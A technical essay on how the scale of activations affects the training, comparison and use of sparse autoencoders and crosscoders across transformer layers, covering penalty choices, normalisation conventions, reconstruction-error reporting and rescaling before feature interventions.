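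Some autoencoders instead use an L0 penalty, which adds a fixed amount to the loss for each active feature. Multiplying the inputs by c then multiplies the squared error by c² but leaves the penalty unchanged, so the same penalty setting is 25 times weaker relative to the error at layer 20. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained more than 400 autoencoders of this kind on Google's Gemma 2 models. They rescaled all the inputs to a common size because raw norms varied by orders of magnitude between the places in the model where they recorded activations. The effect of their bandwidth setting, which controls how the activation thresholds learn, also depends on the scale of the inputs.

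TopK training avoids having to balance two loss terms. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) keep the k largest feature values for each token, set the rest to zero and minimise only the squared error. Multiplying the inputs and biases by c leaves the order of the features unchanged and multiplies the whole loss by c², so the best autoencoder uses the same features. TopK also avoids the shrinkage of active features that an L1 penalty causes. k must still be chosen for each layer, because the same k may reconstruct one layer better than another.

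Activation scale can matter again in BatchTopK, a variant that fixes the average number of active features per token across a batch instead of the number for each token. Tokens with longer vectors tend to produce larger feature values, so they get more active features than average. If a batch mixed raw vectors from layers 6 and 20, the longer vectors from layer 20 would account for most of the active features.

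### One dictionary for several layers

When each layer has its own autoencoder, it is hard to tell whether a feature at layer 6 and one at layer 20 represent the same concept. Researchers therefore also train one set of features on several layers at once. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) introduced an autoencoder that treats the vector from each layer as a separate training example and uses the same decoder vectors for every layer. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the crosscoder, which reads all the layers together and gives each feature a separate decoder vector for each layer. Public releases now include such models, for example *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers the Gemma 3 family.

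Training a shared dictionary on raw inputs gives more weight to layers with long vectors. With norms of 60 at layer 6 and 300 at layer 20, a relative error of 10 per cent has length 6 at layer 6 and 30 at layer 20. The squared errors are 36 and 900, so layer 20 adds 25 times as much to the loss. Reducing its relative error from 10 to 9 per cent lowers the squared error by 171, almost five times the reduction from reconstructing layer 6 perfectly.

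Lindsey and colleagues normalised each layer separately so that every layer would contribute comparably to the loss. Otherwise, the summed loss would mostly have measured how well each method reconstructed the layers with the longest vectors. They then compared a crosscoder on all layers of an 18-layer model with 18 separate autoencoders. For the same total number of features, the crosscoder had a substantially lower loss, but at large budgets it needed about twice as much computation to reach a given loss.

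Lawson and colleagues divided the squared error by the variance of the inputs, for the same reason. This equalises the layers only if each layer's error is divided by that layer's own variance. Dividing by a single variance pooled across all the layers would leave the ratio of 25 to 1 unchanged. They also standardised the vectors to zero mean and unit variance before encoding them. This matters for their main result because they describe where a feature is active by the share of its total value that falls at each layer, and raw inputs would tilt that share towards late layers. They found that a feature is often active at only one layer for a given token, but that the layer differs from token to token.

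Their reason for centring the streams is less convincing. Before computing cosine similarity between neighbouring layers, they subtracted each layer's mean "to control for changes in the norm between layers". Cosine similarity already ignores length, and subtracting the mean does not equalise the norms. If the streams at layer 20 were those at layer 6 multiplied by five, the cosine similarity would be 1 with or without the subtraction, and the centred vectors would still be five times as long. The subtraction does remove the offset that all tokens share, which is a good reason to do it. The finding that neighbouring layers are more similar in larger models still holds for centred streams.

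### Comparing decoder lengths

In a crosscoder, the length of a feature's decoder vector at each layer measures how strongly the feature is present there. Lindsey and colleagues found that most features are strongest at one layer and weaken, often gradually, with distance from it. They also found that many decoder vectors change direction substantially with depth, even where they remain long.

Decoder lengths are comparable between layers only after scaling each layer. In the earlier example, a feature for the sea would have raw decoder lengths in the ratio 6 to 15 and appear to grow, but after scaling it would peak at layer 6. Rescaling each feature's lengths so that the largest is 1 is convenient for plotting, but it can't correct this, because it multiplies the feature's lengths at every layer by the same number.

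The L1 penalty can distort decoder lengths further. Lindsey and colleagues multiply each feature value by the sum of its decoder lengths over all layers, so the penalty grows with every layer in which the feature appears. By the same calculation as for a single autoencoder, the penalty subtracts λ/2 from the feature's contribution at each layer. On raw inputs with λ = 4, a concept that makes up 3 per cent of the norm at both layer 6 and layer 20 would get a decoder length of zero at layer 6 and a positive one at layer 20, so it would seem to arise somewhere between them.

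Normalising the layers makes the penalty equally strict relative to each layer's norm, but the penalty can still remove a weak contribution. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found this kind of problem when comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. The L1 loss made some concepts look unique to the chat model when both models had them. Training with BatchTopK substantially reduced the problem. They compared models rather than layers, but a decoder length of zero at one layer may also be an artifact of the penalty.

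### Scaling conventions in use

The main training recipes scale inputs to different lengths. Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each token vector's coordinates from that vector, then divide the result by its norm. Lieberum and colleagues divide all the vectors from one place in the model by a single number, chosen to make the mean squared norm 1. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a similar constant that makes the mean norm √d.

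*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) uses a linear map to predict each selected layer from the previous one, then trains the autoencoder on the part the map doesn't predict. The method divides this remainder by its root mean square over tokens and coordinates. The table gives the length of a typical vector in a model with 4,096 coordinates.

| Recipe | What gets its own divisor | Length after scaling | Differences in norm between tokens |
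|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Each token | 1 | Removed |
| Lieberum and colleagues | Each recording site | 1 (root mean square) | Kept |
| Anthropic | Each dataset | 64 (mean) | Kept |
| Poduval and colleagues | The remainder at each selected layer | 64 (root mean square) | Kept |

A penalty setting can't be copied between sets of vectors with different lengths. An L1 penalty would be 64 times weaker on vectors of length 64 than on vectors of length 1, and an L0 penalty 4,096 times weaker. Anthropic's recipe uses a penalty that levels off as a feature grows. It reaches 99.9 per cent of its maximum at a feature value of 1, so it behaves much like an L0 penalty for features of that size or larger. Anthropic's constant is meant to give a penalty setting the same effect in models of different sizes.

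Massive activations inflate a scaling constant based on the root mean square. In the earlier example, where one token in 100 has norm 20,000 at layer 20, dividing by this constant would give ordinary tokens a length of 0.15 instead of 1. An L1 penalty would then be 6.7 times as strict for those tokens, and an L0 penalty 45 times as strict. Lieberum and colleagues leave out beginning-of-text, end-of-text and padding tokens, which probably avoids most of this inflation in Gemma 2. Dividing each token's activation by its own norm avoids it for any model, but the autoencoder then learns nothing about norms.

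For most comparisons between layers, the better default is to scale each layer's activations by a single constant, calculated without the tokens that have massive activations. This balances the layers and is easy to reverse. The choice of scaling matters less in ReSAE because each layer has its own autoencoder and loss, so long vectors in one layer can't reduce the capacity available to another.

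### Reporting reconstruction error

Raw squared error has the same problem in a results table as in a shared loss. The usual replacement is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which divides the error by that of always predicting the layer's mean μ:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − μ‖²

If individual streams lie about 50 from the mean at layer 6 and 250 at layer 20, the squared errors of 36 and 900 both give an FVU of 1.4 per cent.

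Autoencoders with the same FVU can affect the model differently. Lieberum and colleagues found roughly similar FVUs for autoencoders trained on the residual stream, attention and MLP outputs, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raised the language model's loss more than replacing either of the others. They suggest this is because a single write is usually only a small part of the stream. For example, ignoring the means, an FVU of 10 per cent corresponds to an error whose norm is 32 per cent of the original vector's norm. If that vector is a write with one tenth of the stream's norm, the error is about 3 per cent of the stream's norm.

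Differences between models can be just as large. In Lawson and colleagues' results, Gemma 2 2B had a lower FVU than Llama 3.2 3B (0.210 against 0.299), but the reconstructions raised Gemma's loss by 1.48 and Llama's by only 0.35. Massive activations can also make the FVU misleadingly low. In Pythia-1.4B, where one direction holds 96.4 per cent of the variance in the middle layers, an autoencoder that reconstructed only that direction would have an FVU of 0.036.

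In Pythia-1.4B, Poduval and colleagues' method explained less of the variance than ordinary autoencoders did (78 to 86 per cent, compared with 82 to 90 per cent). But when they replaced four layers at once with reconstructions made from an unmodified run, their method preserved the model's predictions better at every sparsity level. When each reconstruction started from activations already changed by the earlier ones, it did better only with 160 or more active features per token. It is therefore best to report the increase in the model's loss alongside the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU).

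The error must also be calculated on the same vectors in every comparison. Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens's learned map before encoding and calculated the FVU on the transformed vectors. Multiplying all vectors by a constant leaves the FVU unchanged, but a general linear map stretches some directions more than others, which changes how much errors in each direction contribute to the FVU. With the map, the FVU for Pythia-410m fell from 0.081 to 0.073, while the increase in the model's loss doubled from 0.41 to 0.83.

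### Converting features back before an intervention

An autoencoder trained on inputs divided by s produces feature values in units of s. Suppose s is 60 at layer 6 and 300 at layer 20, and the decoder vectors have length 1. A feature value of 0.1 then represents a vector of length 6 in the residual stream at layer 6 and length 30 at layer 20. Anyone who edits a feature or steers with it has to multiply by s before adding the result to the stream.

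One can build this conversion into the autoencoder by multiplying its biases and thresholds by s and leaving its weights unchanged. Lieberum and colleagues released their autoencoders with rescaled parameters, so that users can apply them to raw activations. This is convenient for interventions, but the feature values are no longer on a common scale. A value of 20 would be 33 per cent of the typical norm at layer 6 and 7 per cent at layer 20, so comparing values between layers requires dividing each one by its layer's constant again.

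Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, show how much converting between raw and standardised activations can matter. They trained TopK autoencoders on standardised activations from models solving the same mathematics problems in six languages. They then swapped the values of shared features between languages and measured the KL divergence in the model's predictions per swapped feature. But in the main experiment they passed raw activations to the autoencoder, because the patched vector had to return to the model at its original scale.

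That reason justifies converting the output back, but not leaving the input unstandardised. The encoder received vectors whose mean and relative coordinate sizes differed from those in training, so it could select different features. It is safer to standardise the activation, encode it, swap the features, decode the result and then undo the standardisation.

Bogdanov and Huang tried this order on six layers, comparing an ordinary autoencoder with a language-invariant one, which is trained to use the same features in every language. The better autoencoder changed at three of the six layers. At layer 29 of Qwen3-4B it stayed the same, but the ordinary autoencoder's divergence per feature rose from 0.0087 to 0.0539. They report that the language-invariant autoencoder won at four of the six layers with both procedures, but according to their own figures it won at five with standardised inputs.
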